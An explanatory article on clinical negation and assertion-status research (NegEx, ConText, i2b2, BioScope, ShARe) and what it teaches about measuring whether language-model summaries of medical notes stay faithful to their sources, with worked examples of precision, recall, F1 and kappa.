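# What clinical negation and assertion research teaches about testing language models' faithfulness to sources

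## Assertion status and faithfulness: the basic ideas

Clinical natural language processing builds software to read the free text of medical records, such as admission notes and radiology reports. Since about 2001, many researchers in the field have worked on how to tell whether a patient has a disease named in their record. Often the patient does not. Doctors also write down diseases that they have ruled out or only suspect, or that the patient's father died of. Large language models now draft and summarise medical notes along with most other kinds of document, and a model can name everything its source mentions and still lose these distinctions.

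Take an invented note:

> Mrs A, 58, has had worsening breathlessness for three weeks. She denies chest pain. Possible heart failure; echocardiogram ordered. History of pneumonia. Mother had breast cancer. To return if she develops a fever.

And a fluent summary of it:

> Mrs A is a 58-year-old woman with three weeks of worsening breathlessness, chest pain and fever. She has heart failure, pneumonia and breast cancer.

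Every condition in the summary comes from the note, so a check that only matched medical terms would pass it, but the summary gets only the breathlessness right.

| Mention | Cue in the note | Status in the note | Status in the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| breathlessness | none | present | present |
| chest pain | "denies" | absent | present |
| heart failure | "possible" | possible | present |
| pneumonia | "history of" | past | present |
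| breast cancer | "mother had" | true of someone else | present |
| fever | "if she develops" | hypothetical | present |

Each row is a mention, which is one place in a text where the writer names a condition, event or other fact. The fact's assertion status is what the text conveys about it. The table shows six statuses, and a seventh, conditional, applies to a problem that arises only in certain circumstances, such as breathlessness on climbing stairs. The cue is the word or phrase that sets the status. Readers assume "present" where they find no cue, so a summariser that drops the cues makes everything look like a current problem of the patient.

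A cue applies to only part of the text around it, called its scope. Chapman, Chu and Dowling (2007) give the example "She denies headache but complains of dizziness" in *ConText*, a rule-based program for emergency department reports. The word "but" ends the scope of "denies", so the headache is absent and the dizziness is present. Cues can also follow the condition, as in "viral infection is ruled out", an example from *ContextD*, which applies the same method to Dutch records. Some phrases only look like cues. For example, "no increase" contains "no" but does not rule out any condition.

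Negation means the text reports a fact as absent. People differ on where negation ends and uncertainty begins. For *A Large Language Model to Detect Negated Expressions in Radiology Reports*, two medical students labelled a finding as negated only where the radiologist had explicitly ruled it out. They put "Cardiomegaly may be present" (an enlarged heart), "Rule out gallstones" and even "No clear pneumothorax" (a collapsed lung) in the same category as findings that were definitely present. That rule is reasonable for studying negation but would be a poor one for checking a summary, because a suspected gallstone and a confirmed one would carry the same label.

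Temporality is whether a fact is current, past or only hypothetical. It can be hard to judge. Chapman and colleagues counted a condition as historical if it began at least 14 days before the emergency visit, which suited their purpose of spotting acute respiratory illness. But by that rule Mrs A's three weeks of breathlessness would count as historical, even though it is the reason she came. The word "history" is not a reliable guide either, since it can cover years ("history of COPD", a chronic lung disease) or a few days ("No history of nasal congestion").

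The experiencer is the person a fact is true of, usually the patient and sometimes a relative. One sentence can contain facts that differ in these properties. *ClinicalBench* (Stinard, 2026) gives a sentence in which the patient denies chest pain, a sister had a heart attack at 45, and the doctor will consider a statin if the patient's lipids stay high. A single mention can also combine properties, as in "mother never had breast cancer", where the cancer is both absent and about someone else. ConText can record both because it stores negation, temporality and experiencer as separate values, while a single status label can record only one.

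### Faithfulness, truth and omission

An output is faithful if it agrees with its source text, whether or not the source is true. If next week's echocardiogram confirms that Mrs A has heart failure, the summary's diagnosis will have been correct, but the summary will still be unfaithful because the doctor who wrote the note only suspected it. If the doctor misheard her and wrote that she had no chest pain when she did, a summary that repeats this is faithful but false.

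Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, drew this distinction for news. One of their systems added the year 2016 to a summary of an article about the London mayoral election. The year was correct but did not appear in the article. They call such additions extrinsic hallucinations, and misrepresentations of material in the source intrinsic hallucinations. They accepted extrinsic hallucinations that background knowledge supports, but more than 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations they found were wrong. All five errors in Mrs A's summary are intrinsic, and the summary contains no words absent from the source that would reveal them.

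How much outside knowledge to allow has troubled annotators ever since. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, deal with it by definition. Write D for the source document, E for world knowledge and s for a sentence of the summary:

- s is supported if D implies s;
- s is contradicting if D implies that s is false;
- s is out-dependent if D alone does not imply s, but D and E together do;
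- s is fabricated if none of these holds.

Their out-dependent example is a golf story in which a player wins "a green jacket". The summary states that he won the Masters Tournament, which only someone who follows golf can confirm.

Under these classes, the claim that Mrs A has chest pain contradicts the note. "Possible heart failure" neither implies heart failure nor excludes it, so the claim that she has it is fabricated, as are the claims that she has pneumonia and breast cancer. The fever is arguable, since "if she develops" suggests that she has none yet. A summary that states a suspicion as fact therefore gets the same label as one that invents a drug allergy. The definitions are logically sound, but the label gives little help in working out what went wrong or how to fix it.

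Medical researchers more often sort errors by direction. A commission error adds to the source or alters it, while an omission leaves out something the source establishes. The two commission errors that matter most in what follows are reversed negation and overstated certainty. In reversed negation, the output reports something absent as present, or the reverse, as with Mrs A's chest pain. In overstated certainty, a hedged statement becomes a definite one. People also overstate certainty. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes a clinician-written note that turned "i think you've got a little contusion" into a firm diagnosis.

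The summary of Mrs A's visit also omits the echocardiogram and, less obviously, the absence of chest pain. In a breathless patient, that absence is a pertinent negative, meaning an absence that matters to the diagnosis. So the one reversed negation both adds a false symptom and leaves out a true finding.

If the summary had included "no cough", nothing in the note would support it, because the note doesn't mention cough at all. Strictly, that is a commission error. Fatehi, Ghaffari and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions*, are more lenient in a checker for AI-drafted notes. They class unsupported pertinent negatives as ordinary documentation convention and leave them out of the accuracy score, which must reach a threshold for a note to pass, though a separate rule still rejects any note with a critical hallucination. They had found that most notes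 just below the threshold contained none of the kinds of claim that count as fabrication. Their rule spares clinicians many false alarms, but it also lets a negative finding that nobody asked about enter the record without lowering that score.

### Scoring faithfulness

The strictest approach judges a whole sentence at a time. *Averaging Bias* (2026) instructs its checking model to count a sentence as faithful only if the source directly supports or trivially entails every factual claim in it. The second sentence of Mrs A's summary would fail, and the result would be the same with one wrong disease as with three.

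Most current methods therefore split the output into small claims and check each one against the source. *FActScore* (2023) established this approach using atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information. *OpenFActScore* (2025) calls the two steps atomic fact generation and atomic fact validation. The checker may be a person or a judge model, a language model that checks another model's output. The score is the fraction of facts that the source supports. In medicine, *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) checks claims from hospital summaries against the rest of the patient's record and labels each one Supported, Not Supported or Not Addressed. One summary attributed a patient's intubation to worsening septic shock, but according to the nursing notes it was for a procedure, so the claim was labeled Not Supported.

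Splitting text into atomic facts can itself remove assertion status. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) points out that atomic facts often lose the time or condition that made the original sentence true, and proposes attaching such details to the core fact as qualifiers that the checker can mark wrong separately. This helps when an output contains a wrong qualifier. When the output has lost its qualifier, as with "possible" in Mrs A's case, there is nothing to mark, and the error is caught only if the checker rejects the bare claim that she has heart failure.

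The splitter can itself change a statement's assertion status. Chung and colleagues found that 19.8% of the sentences in summaries written by clinicians were not checkable statements, in part because some were instructions and others were questions expressing a doubt. Letting a language model rephrase the text cut the figure to 0.4%. Mrs A's "To return if she develops a fever" is this kind of sentence, and a careless rephrasing could easily say that she has a fever. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) had two physicians inspect 469 extracted facts and found 3.6% unfaithful to their source sentences. Overstated certainty was one of the two main types of extraction error. In one case, a benefit of melatonin that only "some studies" had noted became a general association. Although the rate is low, a splitter that removes hedges would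 undermine a test of whether models preserve them.

Another assumption, which *OpenFActScore* states explicitly, is that whether a source supports a fact is beyond dispute. Chung and colleagues had three clinicians label every claim. Their agreement was 88.5% on claims from machine-written summaries, but 34.0% on the subset of those claims that at least one clinician had marked Not Supported. Part of the drop occurs because this subset excludes every claim that all three marked Supported, but the subset contains the claims that a faithfulness test is meant to find.

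### The measures

All the usual scores compare a system's answers with a reference standard, the labels or facts that the scorer takes as correct. The standard can be wrong. Fox and colleagues checked 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections against the consultation transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note.

Precision is the share of what a system reports that is correct.

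Precision = correct items reported / all items reported

Mrs A's summary makes six claims about conditions and one is right, so its precision is 1/6, or 0.17. Some scoring methods add a penalty for contradicted claims. Jung and colleagues multiply precision by one minus the share of claims that are contradicted. Here only the chest pain claim is contradicted, so the score falls to 0.14.

Recall is the share of what the system should have reported that it did report.

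Recall = correct items reported / all items in the reference standard

The note contains seven facts, counting the echocardiogram and the six conditions with their correct statuses. The summary conveys one of them, so its recall is 1/7, or about 0.14.

F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean, which stays low if either is low.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For Mrs A that is 0.15. A summary consisting only of "Mrs A has worsening breathlessness" would have a precision of 1, the same recall of 0.14 and an F1 of 0.25. *FActScore* measures only precision, so it favours short summaries like this one, as the paper acknowledges.

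Scorers can apply the same measures to software that labels mentions, one status at a time. Precision for "absent", for example, is the share of "absent" labels that are correct. There are two ways to combine the results for all statuses into a single figure.

Micro average = the score computed from the pooled counts of all categories

Macro average = the sum of the category scores / the number of categories

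If 90 of 100 mentions are present and 10 are possible, a program that labels everything present has an F1 of 0.95 for "present" and 0 for "possible". Its micro average is 0.90 and its macro average is 0.47. *Determining Assertion Status for Medical Problems in Clinical Records*, which describes the MITRE entry to a 2010 competition, reports a micro-averaged F-score of 0.9343, but that figure doesn't show how well the system did on the rarer statuses.

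Cohen's kappa measures how far two annotators agree beyond what chance would produce.

Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two annotators each label 90 of 100 mentions present and 10 absent, they would agree on 82 by chance alone. If they actually agree on 90, kappa is 0.08/0.18, or 0.44, a modest score despite 90% agreement. Fox and colleagues report a kappa of 0.177 between two language models grading how serious various clinical details were, and 0.662 between two models working from a written rubric. The models and items also differed, so the comparison is not clean, but one would expect a rubric to improve agreement. Because kappa falls sharply when one label dominates, some researchers, including Jung and Chung and their colleagues, report Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to this imbalance.

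### Why medicine came to this early

Doctors write down what they did not find. In the 90 emergency reports on which Chapman and colleagues tested ConText, 773 of the 1,620 mentions of conditions were negated. *Deep Learning Approach for Negation and Speculation Detection* covers 6,000 radiology reports in which about 15% of all words belonged to negative or speculative statements unrelated to any abnormal finding. A reader who assumes that every condition named in a medical record is present will be wrong about half the time, whereas in other kinds of text a reader might seldom go wrong by assuming that a named thing exists.

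The habit became a problem once hospitals and researchers began to build databases from their notes. As much as 80% of clinically relevant information exists only as free text, according to *A Case Demonstration of the Open Health Natural Language Processing Toolkit* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), so there was strong pressure to extract it. But a surveillance program that counts every "no fever" as a fever could report a false outbreak in a busy emergency department, and a search for endocarditis, an infection of the heart lining, will return patients whose notes contain "endocarditis was excluded" if it ignores negation. The endocarditis example comes from *Evaluation of Doc'EDS*, which describes a French search tool for hospital records that tags negation, family history and hypothesis to avoid such errors. Stinard notes that OMOP, a standard layout for health databases, keeps negated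 conditions out of its table of conditions, so anyone filling that table from notes must first determine the status of each mention. Stinard also complains that current systems, which retrieve passages from records and pass them to a language model, still conflate "patient denies" with "patient has".

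## Rule-based detectors checked against physicians' labels

NegEx, one of the most widely used programs for detecting negation in medical records, consists of a list of phrases and a rule about distance. Chapman, Bridewell and colleagues (2001) introduced it in *A Simple Algorithm for Identifying Negated Findings and Diseases in Discharge Summaries*. Other software first marks the findings and diseases in a sentence, and NegEx then labels each one as negated or not. Most of its 35 phrases are triggers, such as "no", "denies" and "no evidence of", which negate a finding that follows with at most five words in between. A few, such as "unlikely", negate a finding that comes before them. The program ignores the rest, which only look like negations. "Gram negative", for example, describes a type of bacterium.

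Three physicians read 1,000 sentences from the discharge summaries of two intensive care units and marked each of 1,235 findings as present, absent or ambiguous. NegEx negated 77.8% of the findings that the physicians had marked absent (its recall), and 84.5% of the findings it negated really were absent (its precision). An older program at the same university had only six triggers and negated everything from the trigger to the end of the sentence. Its recall was higher, at 88.3%, but its precision was lower, at 68.4%. NegEx's five-word limit explains most of the gain in precision and some of the loss in recall. In a list such as "no fever, chills, nausea, vomiting, diarrhoea, rash or headache", the word "headache" is too far from "no" for NegEx to negate it.

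Three triggers ("no", "without" and "no evidence of") produced 82% of the correct negations. "Not" was much less reliable, correct in only 14 of 24 cases. "We did not treat the infection" and "We did not detect an infection" have the same grammar, but only the first patient has an infection. "Versus" was wrong all 16 times. The researchers had listed it as a trigger, but a doctor who writes "pneumonia versus bronchitis" has not decided between the two. Without "versus", precision would have been 89%.

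NegEx had no label for ambiguous findings. The physicians had called 164 of the findings (13%) ambiguous, and the researchers grouped these with the present ones as "not absent", so NegEx was counted as correct whenever it did not mark an ambiguous finding as negated. Past and conditional statements are also hard to classify with only two labels. Skeppstedt (2011), in *Negation detection in Swedish clinical text*, adapted NegEx to Swedish and examined the sentences where it missed a negation. In 27% of them the patient used to have the condition, and another 12% were hypothetical or conditional.

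The choice of sentences also affected the NegEx scores. Chapman and colleagues picked half of the sentences because they contained a negation phrase. The other half contained none of NegEx's phrases, yet the physicians found 19 absent findings there, and NegEx missed them all. Sentences without such a phrase are far more common in ordinary records, so recall on those records would probably be lower than 77.8%. Some absences take medical knowledge to spot. For example, the physicians marked hepatitis as absent in "She received a Hepatitis vaccine", which contains no negating word.

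### How ConText works

ConText, the 2007 program for emergency department reports, extends NegEx to temporality and experiencer. Every mention starts with three default values: affirmed, recent and patient. ConText then goes through the sentence once for each property, with a separate list of triggers each time:

1. Find the next trigger for the property.
2. If it is part of a pseudo-trigger, such as "no increase", skip it.
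3. Otherwise, take everything from the trigger to the end of the sentence as its scope.
4. If the scope contains a termination term for this property, such as "but", cut the scope off just before that term.
5. Change the value of every condition inside the scope, and go back to step 1.

A few triggers apply to the terms before them, and some have their own scope. "Previous" applies only to the next term, while the heading "Past medical history" applies to its whole section. A mention keeps its defaults if no trigger applies to it.

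Here is an invented sentence that ConText should get right:

> No fever but has chest pain, with no increase in cough.

The first "no" is a negation trigger whose scope would run to the end of the sentence, except that "but" ends it after "fever", so only the fever is negated. The program skips the second "no" because it belongs to the pseudo-trigger "no increase", which leaves chest pain and cough affirmed. Nothing in the sentence triggers a change in temporality or experiencer, so the output is a current cough, current chest pain and no fever, all in the patient.

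The next sentence is a simplified version of one that ConText got wrong in its test:

> She should return if she has chest discomfort, which we discussed with her, or shortness of breath.

"Return" is a trigger for the value "hypothetical", and its scope would again run to the end of the sentence. But "her" is a termination term for this value, because a doctor who writes "her" has often gone back to describing the patient as she is now, so the scope stops before that word. The scope of the trigger "if" stops there too. ConText therefore marks the chest discomfort as hypothetical, but the shortness of breath comes after "her" and keeps its default values. As a result, ConText records shortness of breath as a current symptom, although the doctor only told the patient to watch for it. The error occurs because "her" belongs to a side remark about the chest discomfort, which a program that only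 matches words cannot detect.

The 2007 version of ConText also had no way to mark a condition as uncertain. "Possible heart failure" in Mrs A's note contains none of ConText's trigger phrases, so it would record heart failure as affirmed, recent and the patient's, as it would a confirmed diagnosis.

### The 2007 test

Chapman and colleagues tested ConText on 2002 reports for patients with respiratory diagnoses, looking only at 55 conditions such as cough and pneumonia. One physician with 30 years' experience marked every mention of these conditions and gave each a value for the three properties. He then reviewed the places where the software's list of mentions differed from his own, which added 82 mentions for a total of 1,620. The researchers acknowledge that this review could have pulled his labels towards the software's, but most of the changes concerned which conditions he had marked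 and not their values.

The table below gives the results. The last two columns, calculated from the paper's counts, show ConText's accuracy and the accuracy a program would have had if it had left every mention at the default value.

| Value | Mentions | Recall | Precision | Accuracy of ConText | Accuracy of the default alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| negated | 773 | 97% | 97% | 97.2% | 52.3% |
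| historical | 98 | 67% | 74% | 96.6% | 94.0% |
| hypothetical | 40 | 83% | 94% | 99.4% | 97.5% |
| someone else's | 8 | 50% | 100% | 99.8% | 99.5% |

(The paper's text says 95 mentions were historical, but its results add up to 98.)

ConText was most accurate at identifying who has a condition (the "experiencer"), but it missed half of the conditions that belonged to someone other than the patient. Its accuracy is high because nearly every condition in an emergency report belongs to the patient, which is what ConText assumes by default. Recall is more informative, but the test included only eight mentions of other people's conditions, of which ConText found four. The 95% confidence interval for recall runs from 22% to 78%, so the test could not show whether ConText misses most such mentions or only a few.

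The figure for negation is much more secure, but it came from an easier test than NegEx's 2001 test. The software that prepared the text for ConText had already dealt with some negations, such as "afebrile" (without fever) and a normal pulse rate. The researchers thought the type of report, the short list of conditions and the longer scope might also have helped, but they had not tested the longer scope against the shorter one.

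ConText made 46 errors on negation. Some occurred because its lists lacked a trigger, such as "denying". In "has not been on steroids for his asthma", it negated the asthma. The researchers considered a few cases hard even for people, including "patient does not know if she has a fever". Neither "affirmed" nor "negated" fits this patient, so a program could match the physician's label and still misrepresent the note. Testers need another label for such sentences.

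The researchers also tested how ConText's mistakes affected a larger system that used its output to decide whether each of the 55 conditions was acute, chronic or absent. On 30 of the reports, the system made 51 errors, 22 of them because of ConText, but its agreement with physicians was still high (kappa 0.85). The researchers suggest that this is because clinical reports repeat information, so a correct reading of one mention can make up for a wrong reading of another. A summary usually states each fact once, so errors are much less likely to cancel out.

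### Why "historical" was hard

ConText's developers had hoped to identify past conditions without modelling time in detail, but concluded that this would not work. They found that the meaning of "history" varied and that the program lacked equivalent terms such as "in the past" and "pre-existing". It also classified "awoken at approximately 2:45 with chest pressure" as historical because it did not recognise times of day, and it missed "the last couple of weeks" because its pattern required a digit.

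Some statements had no cue. For example, the physician marked the pain as historical in "When he sits up in bed, he develops pain in the chest". The researchers thought that rules about verb tense might help with such cases.

Applying the 14-day threshold takes judgement, even though the rule is clear. After the physician's first round, the researchers let him use the whole report to decide whether a condition was historical. He then marked recent flare-ups of old conditions as historical. A patient whose asthma began in childhood and got worse yesterday has both an old disease and a current problem, but the scheme allowed only one answer.

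Mowery, Harkema and colleagues (2009), in *Distinguishing Historical from Current Problems in Clinical Reports*, looked for better clues to whether a condition was historical. They took 42 reports of six types, containing 854 conditions, and annotated the time expressions, verb tense, trigger words and report section that applied to each condition. They then ran programs that learn rules from examples. A past-tense verb predicted a historical condition only within the section on patient history. The word "chronic" predicted a recent condition, because doctors used it for the problem they were treating that day. Section headings such as "Past Medical History" and "Allergies" were more useful, and the two learning programs that relied on them found more of the historical conditions than ConText did. However, the learned rules had an advantage in this comparison because people had annotated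 the clues by hand.

In this sample, 87% of the conditions were recent, so a program that always answered "recent" would have been 87% accurate without finding any historical conditions. Mowery and colleagues reported that ConText had 76% recall and 75% precision for historical conditions across report types. Chapman and colleagues concluded in a 2009 study of several report types that telling historical from recent conditions requires knowledge beyond the words around the mention.

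The same problem appears in later work. In ClinicalBench (2026), Stinard traces a group of wrong reference labels to a classifier that read "history of CHF" (congestive heart failure) as a resolved condition, although doctors use the phrase for a chronic one. When the reference was wrong, the tested language model was right 59% of the time, so the faulty labels probably made it look worse than it was.

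### The Dutch replication

*ContextD* (2014) tested the same approach on a larger and more varied collection, with about 12,900 medical terms in 7,500 Dutch general practitioners' notes, specialists' letters, radiology reports and discharge letters. Two annotators labelled every term, and an expert settled their disagreements. The researchers translated the English triggers, tuned the program on half the documents and scored it on the other half.

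The researchers had to add a rule to the translation because general practitioners often write a minus sign after a symptom to say that it is absent, as in "fever-". They also shortened the scope to six words for general practitioners' notes, which are often ungrammatical, and to ten for specialists' letters. They had collected 395 Dutch negation triggers, but the detector used only 23 of them on the scored documents.

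With these changes, the F1 score for negated terms was between 87% and 93%, depending on the type of document. Historical terms scored between 26% and 54%. Their main weakness was precision, which never rose above 41%, so the annotators disagreed with most of the program's "historical" labels.

The program did worse on hypothetical terms. The scored documents contained only 52, and it found four. The paper's abstract gives F1 scores of 13% to 44%, but that range leaves out the general practitioners' notes, where the program found none of 17. About a third of the errors occurred because the program's triggers did not include the Dutch word "bij" ("upon"), which had not appeared in the half of the documents used for tuning. A category this rare provides too few examples to write good rules or to measure how well they work.

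The human annotators had trouble with the same categories. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was at least 0.90 for negated terms in every type of document, but between 0.56 and 0.63 for historical terms and between 0.46 and 0.57 for hypothetical terms. When a letter said that the doctors had considered appendicitis and diverticulitis, one annotator labelled both as recent, reasoning that if the patient had either disease, it was current, while the other labelled both as hypothetical. One annotator sometimes marked a disease as historical because it is usually chronic, whatever the text said.

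These inconsistencies affected the scores. The researchers examined 25 terms counted as wrongly labelled historical by the program and found that the annotation was wrong in eight. The program's own mistakes often involved scope. In "No ophthalmologic explanation for the headache", it marked the headache as negated. Two experiencer triggers had double meanings in Dutch notes, where "pa" can mean "dad" or be short for "pathology", and "oma" can mean "grandmother" or be short for acute otitis media, an ear infection.

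*Negation detection in Dutch clinical texts* (van Es, Reteig and colleagues, 2023) later used the same corpus to compare ConText-style rules with machine learning, for negation only. The rules had an F1 score of 0.857, against 0.944 for RobBERT, a Dutch language model fine-tuned for the task. The gap was widest for general practitioners' notes, at 0.732 against 0.931. RobBERT was trained on other documents from the same collection, an advantage it would not have at a new hospital. A year later, Wen and colleagues still described ConText as widely adopted and saw no clear evidence that statistical methods outperform it.

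### Rare categories and default values

The Dutch program's best results were for experiencer, with F1 scores of 99% to 100%, but these scores don't show how often it recognised a relative's disease, which was the reason for including the property. *ContextD* describes the performance as good, but the researchers had scored the default value, "patient", which applied to between 98% and 99.9% of the terms in each type of document. A program that answered "patient" every time would also have scored 99% to 100%.

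The 2007 study avoided this by counting a success only when ConText correctly changed a default. A faithfulness test can do the same by scoring the statuses that a careless reader would get wrong. Mrs A's summary in effect gave every condition the default values. If her note had also listed 50 current symptoms alongside the five qualified conditions, a summary with the same errors would have been 91% accurate on status while getting every qualified condition wrong.

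Experiencer errors are also hard to measure because there are so few cases. In the Dutch radiology reports, about one term in 1,000 concerned someone other than the patient, so a random sample of several hundred terms could easily contain none. Testers therefore have to search for these cases. Keywords such as "mother" or "family history" will find many, but not cases like the one ConText missed in a report about "the type of bronchitis that is currently being seen in the community".

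*SIFR annotator* describes a French adaptation of ConText that was tested on two collections. One, drawn from death certificates, had only six sentences for experiencer (whether a condition belongs to the patient or to someone else), so a single error could move recall by 17 points or more. The other, from a Paris hospital, had 630 lines for experiencer, more than for temporality or negation. F1 scores for conditions that belonged to someone else ranged from 79.2% to 90.9%. A collection with many relatives' diseases estimates recall more reliably, but it probably overstates precision on ordinary records, which contain far more of the patient's own conditions to mislabel.

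Collecting more text does not necessarily raise the share of rare labels. Agarwal, Searle and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Flexible Extraction of Clinical Event Contextual Properties*, gathered labels from 14 projects at a London hospital trust. Only 75 of about 9,000 experiencer labels were "family", and the proportions stayed the same after the team tried to add more rare cases.

Agarwal and colleagues also tried two small language models from 2023 and 2024, giving each nine labelled examples in the prompt. Llama 3.1 8B recognised 97% of the present conditions and 3% of the hypothetical ones. Its accuracy on this property was 84%, but its macro-averaged F1 was 0.45. They concluded that the models tended to choose the most common label unless the text contained an explicit sign of another, much as ConText does by design. Llama recognised 90% of the family members' conditions, perhaps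 because a word like "mother" is such a sign. It recognised 5% of the conditions that belonged to neither the patient nor the family.

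## Annotated corpora: what was labelled and how well annotators agreed

To score a program on assertion status, researchers need text that people have labelled. The set of labels determines which errors a test can detect, and a score on a label means little if the annotators could not apply it consistently. Many public collections, or corpora, come from competitions in which organisers released labelled records and teams wrote programs to reproduce the labels.

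### One label per problem: the 2010 i2b2/VA challenge

In 2010, the research programme i2b2 (Informatics for Integrating Biology and the Bedside) and the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) ran a competition on 826 discharge summaries and progress notes from three institutions. Annotators gave every medical problem in the notes one of six labels.

| Label | Example | Share of test mentions |
|---|---|---|
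| present | "found to have a mild fever" | 70.2% |
| absent | "denied ever having any chest pain" | 19.5% |
| possible | *Bartonella* infection, with the blood test still pending | 4.8% |
| hypothetical | "if the patient is symptomatic" | 3.9% |
| conditional | "irritable with palpation of the scalp" | 0.9% |
| associated with someone else | "family history of coronary artery disease" | 0.8% |

The shares come from *Improving Classification of Medical Assertions in Clinical Notes* (Kim, Riloff and Meystre, 2011). The example for "conditional" comes from *Determining Assertion Status for Medical Problems in Clinical Records*, MITRE's account of its entry, and the other examples come from *A context-blocks model for identifying clinical relationships in patient records*.

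The scheme has no label for past conditions. Its guidelines count a problem that has gone away as absent, as in "his dyspnea resolved" (dyspnea means breathlessness). MITRE's researchers found that the annotators had not always followed this rule. One note said that a patient's loose bowel movements had resolved, but the reference label was "present".

Because each problem gets only one label, annotators also need a rule for problems that fit several. The guidelines gave some labels precedence over others. *Rule-based Approach for Identifying Assertions in Clinical Free-Text Data* (Sun, Nguyen and colleagues, 2010) describes a program that applies this order: someone else's, hypothetical, conditional, possible, absent, present. Such an order can hide a negation. In one sentence a man denies four symptoms, the last of them "dyspnea on exertion". The first three are labelled "absent", but the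 breathlessness is labelled "conditional", which does not record that he denied it. A summary stating that he gets breathless on exertion would therefore match the label while contradicting what he said.

### Cues and scopes: BioScope

*The BioScope corpus* (Vincze, Szarvas and colleagues, 2008) labels the words that express negation or doubt instead of the conditions. It covers more than 20,000 sentences from 1,954 radiology reports, nine biology papers and 1,273 abstracts. Annotators marked the shortest phrase that expressed the negation or doubt as the cue, and the longest grammatical unit it could apply to, always including the cue itself, as its scope.

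| Text | Cue | Type | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the right kidney without hydronephrosis" (swelling) | "without" | negation | "without hydronephrosis" |
| "Mild bladder wall thickening raises the question of cystitis" | "raises the question of" | speculation | from the cue to the end |
| "A small amount of adenopathy cannot be completely excluded" (swollen glands) | "cannot be … excluded" | speculation | the whole sentence |
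| "Negative chest radiograph" | "negative" | negation | the cue alone |

The adenopathy example contains a negative word but expresses doubt. The radiograph example leaves out what the X-ray was negative for, so there is nothing else to include in the scope. Some sentences have two readings. "No primary impairment" of a body function can mean that there is no impairment, or that there is one but it is not primary. The annotators chose the wider scope in such cases.

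A word can be a reliable cue in one kind of text and a poor one in another. "Or" expressed doubt in 98% of its uses in the radiology reports (as in "viral or reactive airways disease") but in 9% of its uses in the abstracts.

### What status labels and scope labels can catch

Under BioScope's rules, the scope of "not" usually runs to the end of the clause, so in "We did not treat the infection" the scope includes "the infection". An annotator labelling whether each condition is present or absent would still mark the infection as present. A test that counted every condition inside a negative scope as absent would therefore penalise a summary that correctly reported the infection.

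Status labels also cover conditions whose status doesn't depend on a nearby word. MITRE's program correctly attributed 113 problems in the 2010 test notes to someone other than the patient, and 104 of them were in a section headed "Family History" or similar. Some words, such as "afebrile" and "nontender", contain their own negation. When Sun and colleagues extended their rule-based program to recognise such words, its F1 score rose from 0.79 to 0.83.

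Scope labels apply to any statement, whereas the 2010 status labels apply only to medical problems. A tester therefore cannot use the status labels to detect that a summary has turned "we did not start antibiotics" into "we started antibiotics". BioScope's annotators marked negation and doubt even in parts of sentences with no medical term. Their labels also identify the exact words that a tester could remove or swap to see whether a model's output changes. However, they do not mark whether an illness is in the past or belongs to a relative.

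MITRE's team used BioScope's radiology reports to train a program to find cues and scopes, then passed its results to the program that chose the status label. This raised the F-score only from 0.9287 to 0.9298, which was not statistically significant. The team had expected a larger gain and suspected that the radiology reports were too different from the 2010 notes.

### A separate label for each property

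The ShARe corpus (Shared Annotated Resources) avoids the problem of the denied breathlessness by giving each disorder ten separate slots. It contains 433 clinical reports, including discharge summaries and radiology reports, and the organisers of several competitions, including SemEval-2015, have used it. *Design of an extensive information representation scheme for clinical narratives* (Deléger, Campillos and colleagues, 2017) lists the slots in a review of annotation schemes. In the table, the examples for subject and generic come from *Overview of Assertion*, the documentation for Apache cTAKES, an open-source program that fills similar slots. The other examples are invented.

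| Slot | Example | What an annotator would record |
|---|---|---|
| negation | "no asthma" | negated |
| uncertainty | "possible asthma" | uncertain |
| subject | "father has hx of diabetes" | a family member |
| conditional | "wheezes when she runs" | conditional |
| generic | "gave pt a diabetes brochure" | a general mention of the disease |
| course | "worsening asthma" | getting worse |
| severity | "severe asthma" | severe |
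| body location | "fracture of the left wrist" | left wrist |
| time relative to the note | "asthma as a child" | before the note |
| time expression | "asthma since 2019" | 2019 |

With these slots, "denies dyspnea on exertion" can be both negated and conditional. The "generic" slot covers a case that the 2010 scheme lacks. For example, the text doesn't say whether the patient who took home the brochure has diabetes.

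Separate labels also suit events other than illnesses. In *Toward Understanding Clinical Context of Medication Change Events in Clinical Narratives*, Mahajan, Liang and Tsou (2020) labelled 9,013 mentions of medicines in 500 clinical notes. Annotators first decided whether the note discussed a change to the medicine. If it did, they recorded the type of change, when it was meant to happen, how certain it was and who initiated it. The table leaves out the labels for type of change, such as "start" or "increase". Its last two columns give the number of events in the 400 training notes and the F1 scores of a simple classifier (a support vector machine).

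| Property | Value | Example | Events | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| certainty | certain | "In ED, given ativan 1 mg IV" | 1,177 | 0.92 |
| | hypothetical | "pt wants to discuss switching to generic" | 134 | 0.41 |
| | conditional | "hold off on taking hctz" if blood pressure is low | 100 | 0.37 |
| temporality | past | "Started metformin at last visit" | 745 | 0.85 |
| | present | "Plan: incr losartan" | 494 | 0.68 |
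| | future | the hctz instruction above | 145 | 0.39 |
| actor | physician | "Started metformin at last visit" | 1,278 | 0.96 |
| | patient | "pt stopped after 1wk because of GI upset" | 107 | 0.43 |

The two metformin examples come from the same sentence. One mention can have several events, so the scheme can record that a doctor started the drug and the patient then stopped it. A summary that said only "metformin was stopped" would leave out who made the decision, which matters to a doctor checking whether the patient follows the treatment. n2c2's *Contextualized Medication Event Extraction*, the task description for a 2022 competition on this corpus, adds negation as a property.

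None of these labels records the order of events in detail. For a 2012 competition, i2b2 annotated 310 discharge summaries with events, time expressions and the relations between them. Events had a polarity (positive or negative) and a modality (factual, conditional, possible or proposed). The organisers reduced the relations to three: before, overlap and after. In an invented note, a woman who had pneumonia in March arrives in June with a cough and gets a rash after starting antibiotics. The pneumonia is before the admission, the cough overlaps with the admission, and the rash is after the antibiotics. If a summary puts the rash before the antibiotics, it no longer suggests a drug reaction, but only a check on order would find the mistake, because every event is still real and in the past.

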